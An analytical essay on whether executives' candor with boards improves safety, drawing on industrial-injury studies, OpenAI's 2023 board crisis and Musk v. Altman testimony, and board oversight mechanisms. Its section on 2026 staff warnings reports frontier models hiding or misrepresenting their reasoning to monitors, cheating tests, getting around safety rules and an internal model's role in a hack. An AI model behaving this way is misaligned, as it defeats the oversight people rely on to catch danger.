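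A company that just beats its earnings forecast has often strained to do so. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel cite eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below expectations. A manager who expects to fall short can push employees to produce more, or cut spending in areas such as training and preventive maintenance, where cuts have no noticeable effect until later.

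OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, a rate about 12 percent higher. After adjusting for other differences between companies, the gap was 5 to 15 percent. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as one would expect if the strain of meeting forecasts caused them. According to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?*, the pattern was weaker where unions were strong, where companies relied heavily on government contracts, and where injuries raised the cost of workers' compensation more. In each of these settings, managers had less freedom to neglect safety or more to lose by doing so.

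Earlier research found that companies in this narrow band manage their earnings more often, meaning they use accounting choices to make results look better. The same deadline can therefore lead a manager both to do this and to skip maintenance. A researcher who compared evasive accounting with injuries would then find a link even if the concealment caused no injuries. This could explain part of what Hope and colleagues found, since companies struggling to meet forecasts may also have to correct their accounts more often.

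Debt creates similar pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw, in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that when a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, injuries the following year were higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. According to Shen and colleagues, Cohn and Wardlaw also found that injuries rose when cash unexpectedly ran short and fell when extra cash came in. Extra cash can pay for repairs, but there is no obvious reason it would make a chief executive more honest with her board.

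Executives' pay can have the same effect. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* links misconduct toward workers, including safety violations, to share-based pay that gains value as the share price becomes more volatile. Here too, the researchers attribute the link to spending cuts and heavier workloads. The 2022 conference paper likewise found more injuries where bonuses depended more strongly on performance, and fewer where executives' pay included safety targets. Because boards set this pay, a board that rewards risk-taking and is then told nothing about the risks has helped to create both problems.

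Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, comes closest to showing that injuries and earnings management have a common cause. He found more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted and paid less attention to management. These companies also spent less on safety, worked their employees harder and managed their earnings more. One would expect this pattern if weak supervision contributed to both unsafe workplaces and flattering accounts, without either causing the other.

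Candor could still affect safety. Some of the harm from pressure could come through concealment, as when a manager cuts maintenance and hides the cut from directors who would have reversed it. But none of these studies compared companies under equal pressure whose executives differed in candor, so they can't show how much candor itself would improve safety.

### Outside scrutiny and the end of public reporting

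Stock analysts set the forecasts that managers strain to meet, but their attention may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. The link was stronger where internal governance was weak and where few workers belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts covered the company. A plausible reading is that fixed quarterly targets make workplaces less safe, but outside scrutiny helps where internal oversight is weak.

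*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found fewer injuries at companies listed on the stock market than at comparable private ones. Listed companies have to publish far more about themselves, so this seems to favor disclosure. But Shen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cohn and others that found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought listed companies. A buyout usually ends most public reporting, so if disclosure makes workplaces safer, injuries should rise after a buyout.

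The two results may be compatible. After a buyout, a few owners hold most of the shares, have a lot of money at stake, and can demand whatever information they want from management. The people in charge may well learn more even though the public learns less. If that is why injuries fell, the result suggests that candor with the board matters more for safety than public disclosure. But buyouts also free managers from quarterly forecasts, and new owners may replace old machinery, so it is unclear which of these changes caused the fall in injuries.

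### Powerful chief executives

Company-wide figures do not support the idea that dominant leaders are generally dangerous, although accident reports often feature one whom nobody could contradict. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021), by Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik, used 31,924 yearly observations of workplaces from 2002 to 2011. Companies whose chief executives had more structural power, which comes from formal position, had fewer injuries and illnesses and fewer days lost to them. So did companies whose chief executives had power based on expertise.

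Haga and colleagues reason that chief executives benefit personally from a good safety record, and that powerful ones are better at getting employees to take safety seriously. Alternatively, employees under a powerful chief executive may hesitate to report injuries. The fall in days away from work is some evidence against this, since an absence is harder to hide than a minor injury, but employers supplied those figures too.

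Injuries were higher where the chief executive's power came from owning the company's shares. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive and main investor, fits this part of the pattern. An owner is hard to dismiss and pays part of the cost of safety, whereas directors can dismiss a chief executive whose power comes from a title.

These findings make it harder to treat a chief executive's power as a proxy for concealment. A powerful chief executive can withhold bad news more easily, but she also has less reason to fear losing her job if she reports it. A weak one may hide a cracked tank because she expects the board to blame her for it. Haga and colleagues did not examine what chief executives told their directors, so their figures cannot show which of these happens more often.

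## Candor at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their injury records would reveal little about the dangers people worry about most, such as a model that breaks into other organizations' computers, because those dangers would mainly harm outsiders. The evidence on candor comes from testimony, leaks and resignations, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

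### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive after the board had concluded that his lack of candor hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The board belonged to the nonprofit that governed the company and whose mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Its independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they had less to lose financially than most directors from slowing the company down.

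Before the dismissal, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders.

The announcement states the directors' conclusion but doesn't prove it was right. It gave no example of anything Altman had hidden and described no danger to the public. These omissions probably reduced support for the directors. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision moments beforehand. An investment firm suspended a deal that would have let employees cash out shares, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back in less than five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost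 their board seats, and D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors who stayed throughout.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Many of the details came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early funder, accused Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk controls a competitor, xAI, and wanted Altman removed, so his lawyers had a strong reason to present Altman as dishonest, but the witnesses testified under oath.

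*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight.

Toner's best-known example was OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, she said that the directors heard of the launch through social media and not from the company's leaders. In live notes on the trial for The Verge, Lopatto reports that Toner saw screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him.

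ChatGPT ran on a model similar to ones that OpenAI already offered to software developers, so an executive could have considered the launch too minor for the board. Hindsight bias can also distort judgments of that decision, because we now know how important ChatGPT became. Still, directors whose mission is to protect the public would probably want to know that the company is about to offer the public a new chatbot. Not telling the board can be worrying even if the launch wasn't dangerous, because directors who don't hear about a major product may not hear about its risks either.

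McCauley had joined the board in 2018. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports her testimony that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist investor pressure but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. She also accused Altman of fostering a culture of lying that spread to other leaders. Her first point is easier to accept because it does not depend on whether Altman lied. A nonprofit board can have complete legal authority over a company and still rely on the chief executive to learn what the company is doing.

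Sutskever gave the most detailed account in an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He confirmed that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He withheld the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

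Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had gathered evidence for about a year. Much of it was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had not spoken to several people named in the memo because he hadn't thought to, and he didn't recall discussing the idea with the other directors. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

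The directors had an understandable reason for secrecy, but their secrecy meant that Altman could not answer the memo before they voted. They also seem to have neglected some simple checks, although they complained that they lacked reliable information.

Sutskever was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the board, unlike those that worried Mitchell, had an insider who could contradict the chief executive, and he did. Yet even he relied on a colleague's screenshots to find out what was happening at the company.

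The witnesses also had their own interests. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever also founded a new company, but when he gave his deposition he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so any financial bias would have favored OpenAI.

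### Three disputes over safety reviews

The accusations most closely related to safety involve GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, separate from the board of directors, to review models before release. Altman allegedly misstated or left out facts about the safety board's reviews three times.

| Alleged event | Evidence | What remains disputed or unknown |
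|---|---|---|
| In December 2022, Altman assured directors that the safety board had approved several GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that it had not approved the two most controversial. | Press reports | Whether Altman knew that his assurance was wrong |
| Microsoft released an early version of the technology in India before the safety board had finished its review. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning this, and McCauley heard of it from an employee. | Press reports | When Altman learned of the release, and why he did not mention it |
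| In 2023, Altman told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's approval, and cited the company's lawyers. | Murati's sworn testimony, supported by a written message from the general counsel | Whether Altman lied or was mistaken, and whether the safety board reviewed the model |

Murati's account is the best supported, because she testified about something Altman had told her directly. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she called his statement about the lawyers false. When she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, he replied in writing that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Kwon's message is good evidence that Altman was wrong, but it doesn't show whether Altman knew it. A representative of OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About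 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati also testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

Sutskever's memo made the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, but he got it from Murati and never asked Kwon, so the memo and her testimony are not independent evidence. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he did.

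*The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a summary by the news aggregator Tokenfeed, reports that Murati made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway. If this unconfirmed account is right, Altman's statement did not change how OpenAI handled the model, because Murati checked his claim with the person he had cited. Toner reportedly caught the earlier error similarly, by asking for documents.

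The release in India was harder to catch, because the directors had no reason to ask about it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes an article in The Atlantic, also reports that directors had found him less than forthcoming about a breach of the safety board's procedures. Microsoft released the product, so the lapse may not have been Altman's. But if he knew of it when he briefed the directors, he withheld a material fact, because they could hardly judge how well the safety board worked without knowing that a release had bypassed it.

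### Altman's defense, the law firm's review and the verdict

Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His denial is too general to settle what he told Murati about one model. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake, such as Helion, a fusion energy company. Directors would want to know about such interests, as the Towers Watson case suggests, but the interests provide little evidence about whether a model was dangerous.

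Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, has suggested that Altman convinces himself of his own changing sales pitches. If so, some of his false statements may have been sincere over-optimism rather than deceit. This would make him less blameworthy, but the directors would still have needed another source of information.

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI announced the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board, not to concerns about product safety or security. It also concluded that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

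This finding weakens the popular story that the directors discovered a dangerous AI system and tried to stop it. It does not contradict their actual accusation, which was about candor, as was the November 2023 announcement. Directors can lose confidence in what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is unsafe.

OpenAI published only a short summary of the review. People involved said WilmerHale gave its findings orally and did not write a report. Some people close to the inquiry thought it looked mainly for crimes and paid too little attention to Altman's honesty. Taylor and some of the lawyers defended it as thorough and independent. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too removed from the review to judge it. Without a written report,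 outsiders can't check what the investigators asked or how they treated the safety board episodes.

Altman won at trial, but the verdict is not evidence either way about whether he had been candid with his directors. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, because he had sued after the three-year time limit. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit mission. The judge agreed with the unanimous decision and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

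### Whether the alleged lack of candor affected safety

None of the three episodes appears to have caused a security crisis, and nobody has measured any harm that followed from them. The testimony doesn't show that they made people less safe, because it doesn't establish what a completed review would have found in the early version released in India, what OpenAI or Microsoft would have changed as a result, or whether fully informed directors would have delayed a release.

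The safety board may not have been very good at finding dangers. In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy, and Lopatto understood her to mean that there was no clear-cut way to test their safety. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If its early reviews were poor, skipping one may have made little difference to the public. Misleading the directors about a skipped review would still have mattered, because they might have relied on a safeguard that was weak and easy to avoid.

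OpenAI's promise to its own researchers could have affected safety more directly. In 2023 the company announced a team to study how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said it received 1 to 2 percent. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

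If the researchers are right, they planned their work around resources they were never going to get. Telling them candidly that the team would get only 2 percent would not by itself have produced more safety research, though it might have helped indirectly if they had then pressed the directors for more or gone to work elsewhere. Nobody knows how much safer OpenAI's models would be if the team had received the full amount.

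The board announced its doubts about Altman's candor in 2023, before any disaster had happened, so hindsight could not have shaped the directors' judgment as it can in most accident investigations. If OpenAI later has more serious incidents than its competitors, someone could cite the announcement as an early warning. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so such a difference could easily be due to chance, and a fair test would also need a measure of candor at the other companies.

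Companies also differ in how carefully they work, which would complicate the comparison. TechCrunch reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that commercial pressure had compromised the company's commitment to safety, but still thought its approach was better than xAI's. She called her comparison with xAI speculative. If she is right, a company whose directors complained about candor may still be safer than one whose directors have not.

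### Warnings from staff in 2026

More recent warnings concern models far more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigor of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

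*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) is an NPR interview with Robinson, whose main complaint was about haste. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures," and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Executives could follow this approach openly and with the board's approval. If Robinson is right about the culture, more candor with the board would help only if the directors then chose to slow the company down.

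*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, who described models at both companies that were far more powerful than those on sale and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Employees at more than one company said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profit first.

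OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so it could improve security. The employees were mostly anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how representative they are. Alarmed employees also have more reason than others to contact a reporter.

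An executive who is out of touch may never have heard the bad news, or may have judged it less serious than the staff did. The leaders have not hidden the general problem from the public. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who oversees research on keeping models under control, as writing that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe." Altman publicly praised a proposal by his chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. But leaders can give general warnings like these and still say nothing about particular test results.

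There is also little in the staff accounts to connect these problems with Altman's candor. Mills describes similar difficulties at two companies with different leaders, and attributes them partly to training methods that reward models for passing tests. Capable models can earn the reward by cheating or getting around safety rules. Commercial pressure to keep using such methods could make any developer less safe, however honest its chief executive is.

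OpenAI's directors said they were poorly informed, but their experience is not enough to infer whether directors at other developers are better informed. OpenAI's record is unusually full because a dismissal and a lawsuit led people to testify. Its board also has a different job from some others. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Directors at those companies and at Meta must also oversee businesses such as advertising or spaceflight, so they have less attention to give to news of a troubling model test, and structural secrecy may be a greater risk.

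### How far the comparison with hazardous industry holds

Robinson cites nuclear plants on the assumption that AI developers resemble other hazardous organizations. The argument about candor applies to AI developers only if technical staff see the dangers first, leaders control what directors hear, directors can stop a dangerous project, and stopping it would prevent harm. AI developers meet some of these conditions much better than others.

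Technical staff seem to see many of the dangers first. They test models before anyone else can use them, and the people Mills interviewed knew of problems the public could not have observed. After GPT-4's release, Leike warned OpenAI's directors by email that the company was putting products and revenue ahead of safety. Users and outside researchers can find problems too, but only in models they can access.

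Staff at AI developers may misread what they see in their models. Researchers have monitored models partly by having them write out their reasoning, but Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Inspectors may disagree about how long a cracked tank will hold, but inspecting the crack doesn't change it. If a model behaves differently during a test, engineers can give their chief executive an honest but completely wrong report, and the chief executive can pass it on to the board in good faith, so more candor cannot correct the error.

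Even when the tests are sound, people may disagree about what a result means. The FAA could estimate how often the 737 MAX would crash because it had records of flights and sensor failures. AI developers have no established equivalent of that estimate or of the standard injury rate. They do record incidents, but these records are hard to compare across companies unless the companies agree on what counts as an incident and how closely to look for one. Directors may therefore find it difficult to tell whether a chief executive who gives an optimistic account of a disputed test believes it or is misleading them.

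Leaders appear to control much of what directors hear, though less than Rush did at OceanGate. OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian release from an employee, heard directly from Leike, and received a long memo from Sutskever. Insiders at AI companies also often leak information to reporters, which is less common in industries such as oil refining.

Leaks are a poor substitute for regular reports, though. The director who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter learned of it too late to discuss the launch. Fear also keeps some people quiet. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 open letter in which 11 current and former OpenAI employees, and two people from Google DeepMind, said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. The letter gave few details, which could mean that the agreements worked or that the signatories had little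 specific to report. In 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company needs to protect its secrets, but employees who see such dismissals may become less willing to warn anyone outside their team, including a director.

Few outsiders can inspect frontier AI developers. OpenAI, for example, publishes a safety framework and its own evaluations of its models, so readers depend heavily on what the company chose to test and report. American nuclear plants have government inspectors stationed on site, who might find a defect even if no one reported it. Candor is therefore more valuable at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, and a lack of it is harder to detect.

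The directors' power to stop a release is the most doubtful part of the comparison. In 2023, OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal authority, and its independent directors had no shares to protect. Yet when it removed Altman, pressure from investors and employees led to the decision being reversed within days. Boeing's directors did not try to ground the plane after the first crash, so their authority was never tested in this way. OpenAI has since changed its governance, so the episode is only a rough guide to what its present board could do.

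Removing a popular chief executive is also different from delaying a product. The 2023 directors gave employees no specific danger to weigh against their jobs and shares. They might have won more support by publishing a test result and asking for a three-month delay. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns, so the company evidently can delay a release when someone with enough authority wants it to. But if an executive made that decision, it doesn't show that directors could impose a delay against an executive's wishes.

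Finally, stopping a release may not prevent the harm. Emptying the ammonia tank removes the danger to the town, but a developer that withholds a model still has it and may use it internally for research or programming. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." And if competitors release something similar a few months later, one company's restraint would give the public more time but might not remove the danger.

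Directors who first hear about a model when it is ready for sale may learn of dangerous behavior too late. They would need to hear about such behavior during training and internal use, when fewer outsiders could discover it and executives would have the most control over what the board learned.

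## Board information rights and outside checks

OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT's launch from social media and about the release in India from an employee. Both times, they found out only because someone happened to mention it. A board relies less on chance if it regularly receives safety information through a channel the chief executive does not control.

A director with a right to request information can demand the inspection records for an ammonia tank, but she will do so only if it occurs to her to worry about the tank. A duty to report might require an inspector who finds a crack to tell the directors within a day, whether or not they have asked. Directors seldom suspect a danger that nobody has mentioned, so a duty to report is usually more useful to them than a right to request information.

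### What Delaware law gives directors

Delaware law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If executives refuse, the director can sue, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper. But the right covers documents, so it doesn't reach a concern that an engineer never wrote down. A lawsuit also takes time, and few directors want to sue a chief executive they will face at the next meeting. In the accounts of Boeing, Blue Bell and OceanGate, no director went to court for records. John Dow of Pike River could have asked for the consultant's reports without going to court.

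Directors must also try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. This duty comes from Judge William Allen's 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006. Directors are liable if they don't try to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore it.

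For years, shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee a company nearly always lost at an early stage. Strine's 2019 opinion on Blue Bell improved their chances because he expected directors to monitor the danger most central to the business. Zurn applied the same reasoning to airplane safety in 2021, when she let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for having no system to monitor safety and for failing to treat the Lion Air crash as a warning. At a frontier AI developer, a judge would probably expect the board to monitor dangerous models.

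The legal standard is still low. Directors who honestly try to set up a reporting system usually escape liability even if it works badly. A regular report written by the chief executive's staff might therefore satisfy the law, even if it contained only what she wanted the board to hear.

In 2023 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, who had run the personnel department, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must gather information about their own part of the business and report serious warnings upward. This is the closest Delaware law comes to requiring officers to tell the board, although an officer can often satisfy the duty by telling the chief executive, who may not pass the warning on. The duty is also hard to enforce. Laster later dismissed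 the McDonald's case because the decision whether to sue belonged to the board.

A duty that is hard to enforce may still change behavior. Injuries fell at Delaware companies after the *Gantler* ruling made officers answerable to shareholders, though nobody measured whether those officers gave their boards more information.

### Why executives may tell a strict board less

Giving directors more power over a chief executive may make her less willing to talk to them. Adams and Ferreira (2005) developed this objection in a mathematical model, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007 as *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors her. If she shares what she knows, she gets better advice, but the directors can also monitor her more closely. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so she has more reason to keep things from them. Adams and Ferreira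 conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best one.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a chief executive might tell a friendly board about a hazard but not a strict one. Suppose she knows that a tank has a crack and wants to keep using it. She gains 3 points from the directors' advice if she tells them, and loses 10 if they overrule her and have the tank emptied. A friendly board that knows about the crack overrules her 20 percent of the time. She tells it, because she gains 3 points and loses only 2 on average. A strict board that knows overrules her half the time. She keeps quiet, because telling it would still gain her only 3 points and would lose her 5 on average. If directors who don't know about the crack never intervene, the friendly board empties the tank in 20 percent of cases and the strict board never does.

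Now suppose the inspector also reports to the strict board, and 60 percent of his warnings get through. The board empties the tank in 30 percent of cases even if the chief executive says nothing. With these numbers, the strict board is safer than the friendly one if more than 40 percent of the inspector's warnings get through.

The inspector alone does not make her more candid. She loses a net 2 points by telling the strict board but only 1.2 on average by staying silent, because there is a 40 percent chance that the directors never find out. If they punish concealment with a penalty worth another 2 points, she loses 2.4 on average by staying silent and does better by telling them. In general, she will tell them when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, where *L* is her net loss from telling, *q* is the probability that the directors find out anyway, and *D* is the penalty for concealment.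 If the directors would find out only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 18 points. Threatening to dismiss evasive executives therefore achieves little at a company where the board has no other source of information.

An inspector's duty to report to the board, or a hotline that directors control, can inform directors without the chief executive's cooperation. A right to inspect records depends more on executives' candor, because a director needs a reason to look. A right to observe board meetings depends on it entirely, since an observer hears only what the executives tell everyone else.

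An executive might respond to a board's independent source of information by making sure it has nothing to report, for example by postponing inspections. Engineers may also confide less in a safety officer who passes everything to the board, especially if they expect directors to look for someone to blame.

*Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a related model in which directors can learn by talking to the chief executive or by gathering information themselves, such as by reading business data before a meeting. In the model, boards dominated by academics or former regulators, who worry about their reputations, tend to be aggressive, while boards with close social ties to the chief executive tend to be friendly. The article cites Altman's removal as an extreme case of antagonism between board and chief executive. Strict oversight could have made Altman less forthcoming with OpenAI's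 directors, but it would not explain Murati's account, because she was his subordinate.

Chen, Guay and Lambert model how share-based pay can encourage a manager to share information with the board and seek its advice, because he gains when the company does well. That may work for ordinary business decisions, but it is riskier for safety, because one study linked share-based pay that rewards volatility to more safety violations.

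These arguments come from models, and nobody seems to have measured whether executives in hazardous industries tell strict boards less. The models also start from shareholders' interests. Shareholders might reasonably accept less monitoring in exchange for better advice, but people who live near a hazardous site bear much of the risk and get nothing from the advice.

### Five ways around the chief executive

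| Route to the board | Who has to act first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of company records | A director who suspects something | Nobody suspects, or nobody has written the danger down |
| Safety committee with its own staff | The committee's staff | Executives limit what the staff can see |
| Safety or audit head who reports to directors | That officer | The chief executive controls the officer's pay, budget or job |
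| Staff hotline | An employee | Employees are afraid, or do not recognize the danger |
| Outside review | The reviewer | Directors do not read it, or reject it |

Safety committees are the most common of these arrangements, but the evidence for them is discouraging. BP's committee relied on managers' reports, Pike River's had stopped meeting, and the Canadian study of such committees did not confirm that they helped. Boeing created a safety committee after the MAX crashes, yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. That accident does not prove the committee was useless, because outsiders cannot count the accidents it may have prevented. None of this evidence comes from committees with their own engineers, who could inspect a plant unannounced.

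A safety head who reports to the directors can speak to them without waiting to be asked. But that reporting line is of little use unless the board also controls who holds the job. At OceanGate, Rush fired his director of engineering and later left the post vacant. Injuries fell more after *Gantler* at companies where the risk officer was powerful, which is the best evidence for such officers, though it is indirect.

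Jonas Schuett made a similar case about AI developers in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to senior managers. Schuett thought they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that senior managers might capture the auditors, and that auditors help only if they can recognize bad practice. Recognizing it is a serious problem at companies whose own researchers disagree about what a test result means.

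A hotline lets an employee who sees a danger bypass all of their managers. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that American companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more later paid less in government fines and legal settlements. More reports may therefore be a sign of a healthier company, as with the nurses who admitted more mistakes. But the study measured fines and settlements rather than accidents, and companies that encourage complaints may be better run in other ways. A director who wants to know whether a hotline works could ask what happened to the last ten people who used it.

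The best-known example of outside review is in the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, evaluate each plant roughly every two years. INPO ordinarily reports its findings to the chief executive and can go to the board if the company does not respond. American plants have not had as serious an accident since, but government regulation also tightened after 1979, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

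Expert reviewers can also miss serious damage. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been evaluating American plants for two decades when, in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel.

Sending the review directly to the directors, as the Baker panel recommended for BP, would prevent a chief executive from softening it. Directors can still fail to read it, as Pike River's chairman did, or fail to act on it, as East Kent's board did. A board could reduce this problem by requiring itself to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, which would at least create a record that the directors knew about the finding.

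Of the five, hotlines and outside reviews look most useful against an evasive chief executive, because both can work even if she says nothing and no director is suspicious. There is little evidence that either prevents disasters.

### Overload, leaks and lack of skill

Bypassing the chief executive also has drawbacks. Suppose a hotline receives 200 messages a year, four of them about serious dangers. Directors who read all 200 may miss the four, and if the chief executive's staff sort them, the board depends on her again. Somebody who works for the directors has to sort the messages, and should pass on doubtful cases, because a director has time to read 20 messages to find the four that matter.

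Leaks are a bigger worry for AI developers than for most companies. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls might help attackers or competitors, and outside directors often have other business interests. Two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026 run companies that are its customers. To limit the risk, a company can have directors read sensitive reports on its premises and record who read them. But executives could use secrecy as an excuse to withhold information from directors, so it would be better for the board to decide which restrictions are necessary.

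Some directors won't understand the information they receive. Most people with a background in finance would struggle to follow a technical evaluation of an AI model. Independent staff would help with this too. But directors need little expertise to ask whether a model has ever gained access to something it wasn't supposed to, or whether any engineer objected to a release.

### OpenAI's agreements with two states

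OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit now controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions. The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

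The board of OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, and any further information they get about safety and security.

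Delaware's inspection right covers the corporation a director serves, so Kolter needs the agreement to follow what happens at the company. The agreement entitles him only to what executives have already chosen to share with the company's directors. This would prevent executives from briefing those directors without his knowledge, but it would not have revealed the release in India, which Altman allegedly left out of his briefing. The agreement is between OpenAI and the attorney general, and it does not give Kolter his own right to sue.

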